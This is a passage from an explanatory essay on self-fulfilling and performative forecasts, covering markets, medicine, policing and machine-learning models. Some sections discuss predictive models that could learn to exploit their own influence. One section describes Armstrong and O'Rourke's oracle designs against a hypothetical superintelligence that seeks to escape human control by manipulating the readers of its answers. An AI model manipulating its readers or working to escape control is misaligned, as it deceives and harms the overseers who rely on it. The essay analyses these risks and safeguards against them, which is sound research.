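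Even when there is such a route, the training method matters. Neural networks usually learn by backpropagation, which traces an error back through the network's calculations to work out how to change each number. Byrnes points out that this process follows only the calculations the designers intended. If a forecast reduced the error through its effect on the outside world, backpropagation wouldn't reinforce it for that effect. Trial and error would, because it keeps any change that improves the result, whatever the reason. Population-based training works partly by trial and error.

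A commenter on Byrnes's earlier post, *Self-Supervised Learning and Manipulative Predictions*, gives the example of a model that predicts the European Union will pass laws about potatoes. If the text turns out to be about corn, training makes "corn" more likely next time. The commenter concludes, much as Oesterheld and colleagues did, that such training can lead to a self-fulfilling prediction but doesn't select for the one with the lowest error.

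Byrnes nevertheless describes how a model could drift towards self-fulfilling forecasts. Suppose a system learns from a continuous feed of share prices, and people secretly watch its predictions. When it predicts a rise, they buy the share, which pushes the price up. When it predicts a fall, they do nothing, because they don't like betting against shares. Suppose, with invented numbers, that prices rise half the time if nobody acts and 80% of the time if these people buy. The system's predictions of a rise are then right 80% of the time, but its predictions of a fall only 50%. As it learns from its errors, it gradually stops predicting falls.

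Backpropagation alone could make the system drift toward optimistic forecasts, even though nobody in this story wants that. Byrnes suggests including the purchases in the data, so that the system can learn that prices rose because people acted on its forecasts. He also thinks people could leave the system alone, or avoid acting on its forecasts in ways that affect its later data.

A company might create a similar loop on purpose, for convenience. In Byrnes's example, researchers ask a model to name a promising material for solar cells and then train it on articles about whatever material it names, so its answer determines what it must predict next. Byrnes worried that the model could make a particular reasoning error. If it infers that answer X would lead to a consequence Y to which it had assigned a low probability, it should raise its probability for Y. If it instead lowers its probability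 for X, it is choosing answers partly for their consequences, although training never rewarded that. Byrnes labelled the post as brainstorming, and later came to expect that a capable system would mostly correct such errors itself.

Hubinger and colleagues (2023) argue in *Conditioning Predictive Models* that training on a fixed archive of historical data doesn't determine whether a model will take its own influence into account. The model's predictions can't change the answers in the archive, so training neither rewards nor penalises it for considering their effects. What the model does when people start acting on its forecasts depends on how it generalises from its training, which is hard to foresee. The archive also contains many examples of people reasoning about the effects of predictions, and the model might learn to do the same.

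Hubinger and colleagues imagine asking such a model for the price of a share in a year's time, when it has enough information to work out that its users will trade on the answer. It might look for a forecast that remains correct once people have reacted. A forecast of a fall could prove correct because it would cause people to sell. They say they are not assuming that models will generally try to maximise accuracy, only that this is plausible and could be dangerous. That seems fair, since the objection shows that ordinary training on an archive doesn't select for influence, but not that a model trained this way will never exploit it.

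The share example also has an invisible hand among the investors. They would all prefer the price to hold, but each does better by selling once he expects a fall, so their separate decisions produce a result that none of them wants.

### Prices that inform and direct

Market prices were public forecasts long before computers produced any. The economist Friedrich Hayek explained their role in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945) with the example of tin. If a mine closes, or somebody finds a valuable new use for tin, the price rises and people use less of it. Most of them don't know which of these has happened and don't need to. A price therefore summarises what many people know and expect, and it also guides what they do.

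A share price also reflects what investors expect a company to earn and affects how cheaply the company can raise money, which may alter what it earns. Traders who understand this will allow for it, buying when the price is below what the company's prospects at that price would justify and selling when it is above. Their trades then tend to move the price towards a fixed point, a price that is correct given its own effects, even though no trader has to calculate one. This is an equilibrium process in Nozick's sense.

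Officials may learn very little from a share price, even when it correctly reflects the effects of their response to it. Philip Bond, Itay Goldstein and Edward Prescott analysed this problem in *Market-Based Corrective Actions* (2010). Suppose a regulator wants to help any bank whose shares would otherwise be worth less than $50, and her help adds $20 to their value. If traders expect her to make the right decision, shares in a weak bank, worth $40 without help, will trade at $60. Shares in a healthy bank, worth $60 without help, will also trade at $60.

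A regulator who relies on the price alone can't tell the two banks apart. If she helps whenever the price is $60, she will help the healthy bank too. If she never helps at that price, traders will pay only $40 for the weak bank's shares. But at $40 she will step in, which makes the shares worth $60, so no price for the weak bank is consistent with her policy.

She can avoid this problem if she has some information of her own. If her inspectors can estimate a bank's value to within $9, they can distinguish a $40 bank from a $60 one, and the price then gives her the exact figure. The paper's main lesson is that officials can't replace their own inspections with market prices, because they need the inspections to interpret the prices.

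Ben Bernanke and Michael Woodford found a related problem for central banks in *Inflation Forecasts and Monetary Policy* (1997). Some economists had proposed that a central bank watch private inflation forecasts and adjust its policy until they matched its target. Suppose the target is 2%, and forecasters can see a shock, z, that would push inflation to 2% + z. If the bank offset every shock completely, the accurate forecast would always be 2%. But then the forecasts would contain no information about z, and the bank wouldn't know how much to offset. In Bernanke and Woodford's model, strictly targeting forecasts is usually inconsistent with people having accurate expectations.

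A central bank that offsets only part of each shock can still learn something. If it removes a fraction k of the shock, the forecast f differs from the target by

f − 2 = (1 − k)z,

so the bank can work out z and choose the right response, which is k/(1 − k) times the gap between f and 2. If k is 0.5, the multiplier is 1. If k is 0.9, the multiplier is 9, so a bank that misreads the forecast by 0.1 percentage points will push inflation off course by 0.9 points. The closer the bank comes to perfect control, the more a small misreading matters.

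Bernanke and Woodford concluded that private forecasts can help a central bank, but that it also needs its own explicit model of the economy. For both the regulator and the central bank, a forecast can be accurate because officials will act, and so hide the problem that requires them to act.

### The formula that changed option prices

The best-known case of a theory that changed a market concerns share options. A call option gives its owner the right to buy a share at a fixed price, usually by a certain date. In 1973 Fischer Black and Myron Scholes published a formula for what such an option should cost. Robert C. Merton, the son of the sociologist who described the bank run, developed the mathematics further. For a share that pays no dividends, the formula is

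C = S·N(d₁) − K·e^(−rT)·N(d₂).

Here C is the price of the option, S is the price of the share, K is the fixed price at which the owner may buy it, T is the time left in years and r is the interest rate. N gives the probability that a standard bell-curve variable falls below a given value. The two values are d₁ = [ln(S/K) + (r + σ²/2)T]/(σ√T) and d₂ = d₁ − σ√T, where σ is the volatility, a measure of how much the share price fluctuates.

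Suppose the share price and the fixed price are both $100, the option has three months left, interest is zero and volatility is 20% a year. The formula gives a price of about $4. If the option trades at $5, a trader who trusts the formula sells the option and buys some of the shares to protect himself. If enough traders do this, the option's price falls towards $4.

In *Constructing a Market, Performing Theory* (2003), the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Yuval Millo studied how traders used the Black-Scholes formula for pricing options. When the Chicago Board Options Exchange opened in April 1973, its prices often differed considerably from the formula's. Traders began to carry printed sheets of theoretical prices onto the trading floor, some supplied by Fischer Black himself, to look for overpriced and underpriced options. Over the following years, market prices came much closer to the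 formula's. MacKenzie and Millo argue that the formula succeeded partly because people used it. Meanwhile, trading became cheaper and borrowing became easier, which made the market more like the one the formula assumes.

The close fit ended with the stock market crash of October 1987. The formula assumes that a share has a single volatility, so all options on it that expire on the same date should imply the same volatility. Since the crash, options that protect their owners against a large fall have cost more than this assumption allows. Traders still use the formula, but they put in different volatilities for different options. If its use alone had determined prices, the old fit should have survived, so fear of another crash apparently had a stronger effect on prices than the formula did.

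In *An Engine, Not a Camera* (2006), MacKenzie classified the ways an economic theory can be performative. In generic performativity, people in the economy use the theory, though this may make no difference. In effective performativity, using the theory changes the economy. He calls this Barnesian performativity, after the sociologist Barry Barnes, if the economy becomes more like the theory, and counterperformativity if it becomes less like it.

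Chicago before 1987 is his main example of Barnesian performativity. A possible example of counterperformativity is portfolio insurance, a technique based on option theory in which large funds automatically sold as the market fell. This selling may have deepened the 1987 crash, which violated the theory's assumption that prices move smoothly.

The case fits the third premise well, since most traders who used the sheets wanted to make money, not to prove Black and Scholes right. But competition might have taught traders to charge similar prices even without the formula, so it's hard to say how much of the improvement in fit the formula caused.

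### Betting on an outcome one can change

A prediction market turns forecasts into prices more directly. It sells contracts that typically pay $1 if an event happens and nothing otherwise, so a price of 30 cents suggests a probability of about 30%. Anyone who thinks the probability is higher can buy contracts, including people who are able to make the event happen.

In April 2026, users of Polymarket, one of the largest prediction markets, were betting on each day's highest temperature in Paris, as measured by a sensor at Charles de Gaulle airport. *France investigates suspected tampering with weather sensors after Polymarket bets* (Kennedy, Courbebaisse and Baudier Kim, 2026) reports that the sensor's reading suddenly rose to 22°C on the evening of 6 April, after averaging 18°C that afternoon. One user won $14,000. On the evening of 15 April the reading jumped again, from 16.9°C to 21.9°C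 in 12 minutes, while the humidity plunged, according to The Straits Times' *France probes weather data glitch after surge in Polymarket bets*. Bets on the two days totalled about $1.4 million.

Météo-France, the national weather service, inspected the station and filed a tampering complaint with the airport police. Users of a weather forum speculated that someone had used a battery-powered hairdryer, but nobody had confirmed the cause when the reports appeared. On 19 April, Polymarket switched its Paris bets to a sensor at Le Bourget airport.

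A weather forecast is the standard example of a forecast that can't affect its outcome. But bets on temperature are settled by a thermometer reading, and if someone did tamper with the sensor, he changed that reading without changing the weather. Any market that relies on one source has the same weakness. The Straits Times also mentions an Israeli journalist's claim that Polymarket users had pressed him to change a story about missile strikes outside Jerusalem.

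The incentive can be much larger than under a scoring rule. Suppose a contract costs 5 cents because almost nobody expects the event. A trader who spends $1,000 gets 20,000 contracts, and makes $19,000 if the event happens. She can make more by buying more contracts, at least until her purchases push up the price. A forecaster paid by the Brier score can at most bring her score down to zero, the best possible score.

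Sometimes a person who isn't trading can influence the outcome that a market forecasts. Brian Armstrong, the chief executive of the cryptocurrency company Coinbase, said at the end of a call with investors in October 2025 that he had been following a prediction market on what the company would say. He then read out several of the words people had bet on. The market had caused the event it was supposed to forecast, although the sums were small and he presumably meant it as a joke.

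A profitable bet can also reflect inside knowledge. Kennedy and colleagues mention a trader who made nearly a million dollars over two years by correctly predicting American and Israeli military action against Iran, which raised suspicions of insider trading. If those suspicions are right, the trader knew about the attacks in advance but didn't cause them. Insider trading may be illegal or unfair, but it can make a price a better forecast, whereas tampering with a thermometer to win a bet on the temperature makes the price a forecast of the tampering.

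Allyn (2026) reports that in the United States, the federal Commodity Futures Trading Commission regulates such markets lightly, while dozens of states have sued to have the apps regulated as gambling businesses. The Paris bets were on Polymarket's unregulated overseas exchange.

These cases are poor examples of an invisible hand. If someone heated the sensor to win a bet, he intended the result. Nozick calls the opposite of an invisible-hand explanation a hidden-hand explanation, which shows that events that looked accidental or unrelated were the product of design. Météo-France suspects deliberate tampering. The market's operators didn't intend it, but their contract created the reason for it.

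Well-known investors can influence prices without any such trick. Suppose Warren Buffett, whose company Berkshire Hathaway beat the market over several decades, buys a share at $50 and his order raises the price to $54. Other investors take this as a sign that the share is worth more, and their purchases raise the price to $60. If he was forecasting a higher share price, his forecast has partly fulfilled itself. But if he was forecasting the company's profits, higher demand for its shares may do little to make the forecast true, and the price will probably fall back if the profits disappoint.

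His warnings could have the opposite effect. Suppose he says that private equity funds, which buy companies outside the stock market, will earn poor returns. Investors withdraw money, so the funds can afford fewer companies and choose only the most promising. If their managers are good at choosing, the return on each dollar rises and the warning looks mistaken. This argument would be hard to test because many other things affect returns, but it shows that a trusted forecaster can move a price and the underlying result in opposite directions.

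### Where the analogy fails

Smith's merchant benefits his country because he makes a profit only by supplying something that people will pay for, which ties his interest, at least loosely, to theirs. A forecaster who is rewarded for accuracy has no such tie. The ratings company's alarmist model gets a better score when more banks fail, but it would score equally well by predicting 0% every time, and far fewer banks would then fail. An invisible hand that works through accuracy could therefore produce good or bad outcomes, as Nozick's descriptive definition allows, but Smith's argument gives no grounds for expecting good ones.

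Smith's case also depends on many merchants each making their own judgement. If 100 lenders independently estimate a risk and each is typically wrong by 10 percentage points, their average estimate will typically be wrong by only about one point. If all 100 buy the same equally inaccurate forecast, their average will typically be wrong by the full 10 points, and they will all act on the same mistake. A market of small traders can correct an error because some of them will bet against it, but this becomes less likely as more of them rely on one forecaster.

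Finally, no one runs Smith's market, but somebody chooses how to train and select a forecasting model. Nozick raises a similar question about institutions that people design so that a certain pattern will emerge. The pattern is invisible to those inside the institution but not to its designers. A company that tests models on live users may not know at first that it is selecting for influence, and in that case the invisible hand describes its position fairly well. But it can run tests like those of Krueger and colleagues, or compare its models on the same outcomes. If it finds that a model is winning through influence, it has both the power to change the outcome and the foresight that Curren describes. If it then keeps the model because the influence improves its scores, the company has chosen that outcome.

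## What a record of accuracy cannot show

A company can't tell from a model's accuracy score whether the model predicted outcomes that would have happened anyway or helped cause them. Suppose a lender's model flags 100 borrowers as likely to default. The lender charges them more interest, and 70 of them default. Perhaps all 70 would have defaulted at the ordinary rate, or perhaps only 40 would have, and the higher rate caused the other 30 to default.

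If the model gave each borrower a 70% chance of default, it is perfectly calibrated in both worlds, with an average squared error of 0.21. In the notation of the bank example, q₁ is 70% in both, but q₀ is 70% in the world where the flag did nothing and 40% in the world where it did harm. The lender has only observed q₁. The flag may even have prevented defaults, since all 100 borrowers might have been heading for default before the higher rate shocked 30 of them into cutting their spending. The record is therefore compatible with any influence from −30 to +70 percentage points.

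More data of the same kind wouldn't help. After observing a million flagged borrowers, the lender would know q₁ very precisely but still not know q₀. Borrowers without a flag are a poor comparison, because they were probably safer to begin with. Perdomo's predictor, which could appear to have no influence, raised the same difficulty.

### Mistakes that nobody notices

Forecasters usually discover their errors when events don't match their forecasts. King and Mertens point out that a self-fulfilling prediction removes this signal. They imagine a city whose crime-prediction software develops a bug, so that the "hotspots" it lists each day are essentially random. Three police captains use these forecasts in different ways.

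One captain sends extra officers to the hotspots. They record more crime there, and after a month the forecasts look fairly good. Another captain keeps the number of patrols the same but rotates her officers through the hotspots so that they share the hardest work. She finds no more crime there than elsewhere and starts looking for the fault. A third captain steers officers away from the hotspots to spare them stress. Her officers record little crime there, so she also learns that something is wrong.

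Only the captain who made the forecasts come true has no reason to doubt them. She will probably trust the software more, and if its designers retrain it on her figures, the random hotspots will become evidence for new forecasts. Checking forecasts against results, normally good practice, gives false reassurance here.

*The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* argues that the main obstacle to learning is the same whether or not a prediction altered the outcome. Even if every patient in the life-support case would have had a poor outcome anyway, the doctors couldn't tell that from their record. King and Mertens warn against treating the absence of bad news in such a record as good news, because the doctors have had no feedback.

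*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes how retraining can entrench a mistake. In its hypothetical case, a hospital offers ECMO, a treatment in which a machine adds oxygen to the blood outside the body, only to patients with at least a 10% chance of survival. A model gives 9% to a patient with severe lung failure who has had a stem-cell transplant. The hospital withholds ECMO and the patient dies, as do others like him. When the hospital retrains the model on these deaths, the forecast for such patients falls to 0%. Better ECMO machines might meanwhile have saved some of them, but the hospital won't find out because it never gives these patients ECMO.

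*Artificial intelligence and medical futility* suggests giving less weight to outcomes that earlier decisions influenced, and looking for patients whom doctors treated despite a poor forecast. That would be better than counting every death as confirmation of the forecast. But doctors may have treated those patients because they looked stronger than others with the same forecast. If so, their survival would make the treatment look more promising than it is for the others.

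### Harmful models that predict well

A model can even become better at telling patients apart because it is harming some of them. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with radiotherapy for patients with end-stage cancer. Because the treatment has side effects, a hospital decides to reserve it for the patients likely to live longest. It uses a model that predicts whether a patient will survive six months from how fast the tumour is growing. Patients with fast-growing tumours tend to die sooner, so they lose the treatment. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital is withholding it from the patients it would help most.

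Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 patients have slow-growing tumours and 100 have fast-growing ones. When the hospital treated everyone, 60 patients with slow-growing tumours and 40 with fast-growing ones survived six months. Radiotherapy made no difference to the slow-growing tumours, but without it only 20 patients with fast-growing tumours survive. The new policy reduces the number of survivors from 100 to 80.

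Medical researchers often judge a model by its discrimination, meaning how well it separates patients who have an outcome from those who don't. The usual measure is the AUC (area under the curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen survivor had a higher forecast than a randomly chosen non-survivor, counting a tie as half. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1. In this example the AUC rises from 0.60 to 0.71 because one group is dying sooner, which widens the gap between the two groups.

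The theorem covers a simple setting in which patients differ in one yes-or-no feature and the mix of patients stays the same. The hospital used to treat either everyone or no one, and now treats only those whose forecast is above a cut-off. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that if the treatment doesn't make the predicted outcome less likely in either group, the AUC can't fall after the model comes into use. They call such a model self-fulfilling, a looser use of the term than requiring a forecast to come true. If the hospital has also withdrawn a treatment that was helping, the model is both self-fulfilling in this sense and harmful. This result holds however accurate the model was on past patients.

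Good models can look worse for the opposite reason. Suppose that, without treatment, 40 of 100 high-risk patients and 10 of 100 low-risk patients would have a heart attack. If a hospital starts giving the high-risk patients a drug that halves their risk, heart attacks fall from 50 to 30, and the AUC falls from 0.70 to 0.60. A hospital that watched only the AUC might abandon the model.

Within this setting, a change in the AUC does show whether the new policy helped, but only to someone who knows what the hospital did before:

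| Earlier policy | Patients the hospital now treats | If the AUC rises | If the AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat everyone | Those likely to do well | Harmful | Beneficial |
| Treat no one | Those likely to do well | Beneficial | Harmful |
| Treat everyone | Those at high risk | Beneficial | Harmful |
| Treat no one | Those at high risk | Harmful | Beneficial |

Even in simulations limited to treatments that help on average, van Amsterdam and colleagues found harmful policies that raised the AUC by more than 0.1. They also noted that American and European medicines regulators' guidance on monitoring such models dealt mostly with predictive performance.

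Calibration reveals more than discrimination here. The model forecast 40% survival for patients with fast-growing tumours, but only 20% now survive, so it is no longer calibrated. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that a model calibrated on past patients stays calibrated after deployment only if, for each group, the treatment stayed the same or changing it did not affect the outcome. A model that is calibrated both before and after deployment has therefore not improved patients' outcomes, which makes it useless for choosing treatments.

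A hospital could check whether a model influences survival by testing whether it has lost calibration, but this test has three weaknesses. Survival may have changed for another reason, such as a new drug or a different way of nursing. A hospital that notices the lost calibration may retrain the model, which will then correctly forecast 20% survival under the harmful policy. The proof also relies on each forecast belonging to only one kind of patient. If two kinds share a forecast, and losing the treatment helps one as much as it hurts the other, the model can stay calibrated while changing what happens to both.

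### From past data to future use

The lender, the captain and the hospital all collected their data while people were acting on the forecasts, so they couldn't see what would have happened otherwise. Investors who test a model on old prices have the reverse problem. Nobody was acting on its forecasts at the time, so the prices don't show what will happen once somebody does.

Schmitt (2026), in *Algometrics*, proves this for a very simple market:

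Y = μ(H) + βA + ε.

Y is the next return on a share, H is the history so far, and μ(H) is the expected return given that history if nobody acts on a forecast. A is the size of the trade that a forecast prompts, β is the effect of each unit of trading on the return, and ε is random noise. In the old data A is zero, so every value of β fits the data equally well, but the model's error after deployment depends on β.

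Suppose the model forecasts μ(H) perfectly and the trade is as large as the forecast. Suppose also that μ(H) has a mean of zero and a variance of 1, and that the noise has a variance of 0.25. The expected squared error is 0.25 on past data and 0.25 + β² once people trade, so it stays the same if β is zero and becomes five times as large if β is −1. A longer price history can't show which will happen.

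Influence can also change which model is best. Schmitt compares a bold forecaster, who predicts the full return that history suggests, with a cautious one, who predicts a quarter of it. On past data with the same variances, the bold forecaster has an error of 0.25 and the cautious one 0.81. Now suppose that trading on a forecast pushes the return the other way, by k points for each point of the forecast. The more traders use similar models, the larger k becomes. The errors are then

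bold: k² + 0.25

cautious: (0.25(1 + k) − 1)² + 0.25.

When k passes 0.6, the ranking reverses. At k = 1, the bold forecaster's error is 1.25 and the cautious one's is 0.50. Each error is measured in the market that the forecaster's own followers create, so the two errors come from different sets of returns. Someone deciding which model to use needs this comparison, but an ordinary leaderboard doesn't provide it.

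Schmitt's market is invented, and real ones are much more complicated. He cites some evidence that the same kind of thing happens in practice, including research showing that patterns in share prices lose predictive power once they are widely known, and the crisis of August 2007, when many funds with similar computer-driven strategies failed at once. He also shows that the gap between a model's error on past data and its error in use has a limit, which depends on how strongly the market reacts and how much people trade on the model. Whether a model can safely be judged on old prices may therefore depend on how much money it moves, however simple or complicated it is.

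### Varying the forecast

The lender could hide some of the flags to find out whether they influence defaults. Of the 100 borrowers the model would flag, it would charge 50, chosen at random, the higher rate and treat the other 50 as if the model had never flagged them. If the flag has no influence, about 35 borrowers in each group will default. If it has the influence described earlier, about 35 of those charged the higher rate will default, but only about 20 of the others.

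A hundred borrowers are just enough to detect an effect this large. The estimated difference would be 30 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from about 11 to 49. The lender would need about a hundred times as many borrowers to detect an effect of three points equally clearly.

The hidden group also measures the model's insight. Suppose 40% of its members default, compared with 10% of the borrowers the model had not marked as risky. Both groups paid the ordinary rate, so the model did pick out riskier people. Its record of 70 defaults in 100 came partly from this insight and partly from the flag's influence. The experiment separates the two, but it can't identify the 30 people whom the flag pushed into default.

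Van Amsterdam and colleagues regard a trial that randomly gives some carers access to a model, and others not, as the best way to show that using it is safe. Researchers then compare how the carers' patients fare instead of how accurate the forecasts are. In hospitals, it often makes more sense to randomise doctors or wards than patients, since a doctor who has seen the model's forecasts for some patients may start treating others differently. Balcarcel and colleagues agree that such trials are valuable but warn that they are expensive, sometimes unethical, and can take so long that the model is out of date by the end.

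Sometimes forecasts vary at random by accident. In King and Mertens's story, the bug made the software choose hotspots without regard to crime, so they were, on average, like everywhere else. If officers recorded more crime in the hotspots, the difference must have come from the extra patrols. An analyst who knew about the bug could therefore use the captain's figures to measure the influence of the forecasts. The captain, who didn't know about it, took the same figures as proof that the forecasts were good.

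Other accidents can serve the same purpose. If a company introduces a model in one office before another, and the timing has nothing to do with the customers, the later office provides a comparison group. Schmitt proves that, in his simple market, enough variation of this kind in trades makes it possible to estimate β and therefore the model's error after deployment. The bound on the estimate's error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of observations.

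### Learning from forecasts that nobody randomised

Most organisations neither randomise their forecasts nor have a bug that happens to reveal the forecasts' effects. In *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions*, Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang (2022) asked when ordinary records are enough to learn a forecast's effect. In their set-up, an outcome depends on a person's features and on the forecast the person received. They wanted to know what would happen to someone with the same features but a different forecast.

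The obstacle is that most models always give the same forecast to people with the same features. Suppose a lender's forecast p simply equals x, a measure of debt between 0 and 1. Here are two possible rules for the chance of default:

0.8x and 0.2x + 0.6p.

The forecast has no influence under the first rule and a lot under the second. Because p equals x for every borrower, the two rules fit the lender's records equally well. But if the lender switches to a model that forecasts x/2, a borrower with x = 0.5 has a 40% chance of default under the first rule and 25% under the second. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues prove that records from a model without any randomness can't distinguish such rules unless the analyst can make further assumptions.

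They give three conditions that solve the problem. One is randomness in the forecasts, which an organisation may already have added for another reason, such as privacy. To predict the effects of a new model, the analyst needs the old model to have had some chance of giving each person the forecast the new one would give. If the old model never gave a heavily indebted borrower a low forecast, its records don't show how such a borrower would respond to one.

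Cut-offs can also help to measure a forecast's effect. Imagine that the lender flags anyone whose debts exceed 60% of income and charges them a higher rate. Borrowers at 59% and 61% are nearly alike, but only those at 61% pay more. If the default rate rises smoothly with debt except for a jump from 40% to 70% at the cut-off, the flag has raised the risk there by 30 percentage points. Economists call this a regression discontinuity design. It works only if nothing else changes suddenly at the cut-off, and on its own it gives the effect only for borrowers near that point. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues extend the result to everyone by assuming that a given forecast adds the same amount to each person's outcome, which may well be false for borrowers with very different debts.

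The remaining condition is that the forecast depends on the features in a more complicated way than the outcome directly does. Suppose the lender's forecast is

p = 0.5x² + 0.5x,

and the analyst knows that debt itself affects default only in a straight line. The records show that the chance of default is 0.3x² + 0.5x. The curved part, 0.3x², can only have come through the forecast, so each point of the forecast must add 0.3/0.5 = 0.6 points to the risk. This is clever but fragile. If debt itself affects default along that same curve, the forecast may have no influence at all, and the records would look exactly the same.

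Mendler-Dünner and colleagues tested these conditions on American census data, to which they added invented effects of forecasts on income. They trained a second model to predict outcomes from both the features and the original forecasts. When none of the conditions held, the second model was worse at predicting the effect of a new forecasting system than it would have been without the forecasts as an input, because it attributed outcomes entirely to the forecasts, even the part due to people's features. When any one of the conditions held, even if that was only a little randomness, it did about as well as a model trained on data from the new system.

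None of this is possible unless someone keeps the forecasts alongside the outcomes, and Mendler-Dünner and colleagues say that standard datasets rarely include the forecasts. Their method also assumes that forecasts don't change people's features, so it wouldn't fit loan applicants who close credit lines to get a better score. And it assumes that a forecast about one person doesn't affect anyone else, which is far from true in a bank run. If a warning about one bank frightens the customers of another, the second bank no longer shows what would have happened without the warning, and comparing the two will probably understate the harm.

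The fourth premise is therefore true of a record that contains only forecasts and outcomes, however long, but false if forecasts varied for reasons unrelated to the outcome and somebody knows how they varied. The general conclusion that nobody can tell a predictor from a force that shapes outcomes is too strong, because lenders, hospitals and police departments could often find out whether their forecasts affect outcomes by changing or withholding some of them.

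A forecast's effect is probably harder to measure when it concerns a single public event. A forecast of an election or a treaty reaches everybody at once, and nobody can hold the same election again without it. Researchers can show the forecast to some voters and not to others, and measure whether it changes who votes. But this doesn't measure the forecast's effect through donors, candidates and journalists, who also read it and whose reactions reach voters in both groups.

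## Forecasts designed to have no influence on their own result

It is hard to find out how a forecast affected an election, but a forecaster can try to prevent any effect in advance. The simplest way is to seal the forecast until officials have counted the votes. No donor, candidate or journalist can then react to it, so a good record can only come from insight or luck. Metaculus did something similar in its spring tournament by hiding the bots' answers. Sealing works well for testing forecasters, but a sealed forecast can't help anyone make a decision.

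Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) described an extreme case of this trade-off in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*. They imagined a superintelligent AI system that can only answer questions but has the goal of escaping human control, and assumed that at least one possible answer would get its readers to release it. If the operators always switched the system off before anyone saw its answer, it would gain nothing by manipulating them. But it would also have no incentive to answer well, because no reward would depend on the answer.

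### Scoring only the answers nobody reads

Their solution, the counterfactual oracle, hides a small share of its answers at random and earns rewards only for those. It works in four steps:

1. Someone asks a question that has a measurable answer, such as whether a bank will fail this month.
2. The system answers, and a random draw decides whether to hide the answer. The chance of hiding it might be 1%.
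3. If the draw hides the answer, nobody ever reads it. An automatic process waits for the outcome and rewards the system using a proper scoring rule.
4. Otherwise the system gets a reward of zero and shuts down, and only then do people read the answer.

The system can earn a reward only when nobody reads its answer, so it does best by forecasting what happens in that case. Suppose the bank has a 30% chance of failing if nobody reads the forecast. The best answer is then 30%, with an expected squared error of 0.21. The system can't improve on this by frightening depositors, because they never see the answers that can earn a reward.

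In the other 99% of cases, people read the forecast of 30%. If they respond according to R(p) = 0.2 + 0.6p, the chance of failure becomes 38%. The forecast is correct when nobody reads it, but eight percentage points too low when people do. A published forecast would have to be 50% to be correct.

Armstrong and O'Rourke produced the same gap in a small experiment. A simple neural network predicted the profits of 26 invented companies. If nobody saw the prediction, a company's profit was a fixed number between 0 and 25. If people saw it, the profit was 70% of that number plus 60% of the prediction, so a company that would have earned 6 earned 7.8 after a published prediction of 6. The network's error fell to zero only on hidden predictions. A network that predicts the fixed numbers perfectly still has an average squared error of about 19 when its predictions are published.

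Whether this gap matters depends on what the reader wants to know. A depositor deciding whether to withdraw her money needs the 38% figure, which is the chance of failure once others have read the forecast too. But *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) notes that when people ask about future risks, they want self-defeating predictions. A counterfactual forecast suits them because, like the engineer's warning about the bridge, it can still be correct if they prevent the outcome.

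As a by-product, the hidden answers allow the same kind of comparison as the lender's hidden flags, so the operators can judge separately how well the system predicts and how much its predictions affect the result.

The main drawback is that the oracle learns only from hidden answers. If 1% of answers are hidden, it needs about 50,000 questions to get 500 scores. The automatic process also has to check the result without anyone acting on the answer. A question about whether a medical treatment will work is useful only if somebody tests the treatment even when the answer stays hidden. The operators also must not respond to a hidden answer by asking a second oracle the same question. If the first oracle predicts that they will, it will forecast a world in which people have read the second oracle's answer.

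*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* describes a variant in which the answers are hidden only in the world model the system uses for planning. This avoids hiding real answers, but the forecast then depends on how well that model describes a world in which nobody reads the answers.

Armstrong and O'Rourke also propose an oracle that can only choose from a short list of answers that people have judged safe. This restriction limits how far the oracle can manipulate its readers, but it doesn't prevent self-fulfilling forecasts. If depositors respond according to R(p) = 3p² − 2p³, an oracle that may say only "certain to fail" or "certain to survive" will be right whichever it chooses. Armstrong and O'Rourke say that questions whose answers determine the outcome are the worst ones to ask such an oracle.

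### A separate forecast for each response

A forecaster need not hide anything if she gives a separate forecast for each way people might respond. In *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, Philip Boeken, Onno Zoeter and Joris Mooij illustrate this with Covid-19. Suppose policymakers impose social distancing whenever a forecast puts the chance of many cases above 50%, and distancing always works. As with the regulator who rescued banks after a high forecast, no single forecast can be correct. But the forecaster can say that there will certainly be many cases without distancing and few with it. The policymakers then impose distancing, and cases stay low as she forecast.

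Her forecast still caused the distancing. It just had no further effect on the number of cases once the policymakers had decided. Boeken and colleagues call this property forecast-invariance and define it as

P(Y | A, do(F)) = P(Y | A).

Y is the outcome, A is the action people take, and do(F) means that someone sets the forecast to F. The equation holds if, for any given action, changing the forecast doesn't change the probability of the outcome. In that case, there is exactly one correct conditional forecast, and it doesn't depend on what the forecaster says.

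Their first theorem concerns an analyst who knows which things can affect which others, but not how strongly or in what way. She can be sure that a correct conditional forecast exists only if the things she conditions on block every path from the forecast to the outcome. If any path stays open, a correct forecast may still exist, but she can't be sure that it does.

In practice, a conditional forecast can often still influence its own result. Suppose the analyst forecasts the bank's chance of failure with and without a rescue by the regulator, but depositors also read her forecasts. If she publishes p as the chance of failure without a rescue, the actual chance in that case is 0.2 + 0.6p. Her conditional forecast then influences its own result just as the ordinary one did. To remove this influence, she would also have to condition on how much money depositors withdraw.

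*Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) gives a more everyday example. Someone asks how much he would enjoy lunch at each of several restaurants but doesn't specify what he would order. A prediction that he won't enjoy his meal may lead him to order something cheap, which he then doesn't enjoy. Listing the possible actions in more detail, for example by asking about every dish separately, leaves less room for influence. But the list soon becomes very long, since ten yes-or-no details make 1,024 combinations.

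According to Boeken and colleagues, some Covid-19 forecasters in Germany and Poland took a simpler approach. They forecast over periods so short that new public health measures would have little time to affect the results. This reduces the forecasts' influence without attaching conditions to them, but rules out the longer forecasts that policymakers probably need most.

### The effect of an action

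A conditional forecast can be correct and still lead to a bad decision, for the same reason that the election question couldn't show whether a Democratic victory harms the economy. *Futarchy's fundamental flaw*, a critique of the proposal to let prediction markets choose policies, uses vitamin D as an example. People with high vitamin D levels die at lower rates, but they are also richer, thinner and less likely to smoke.

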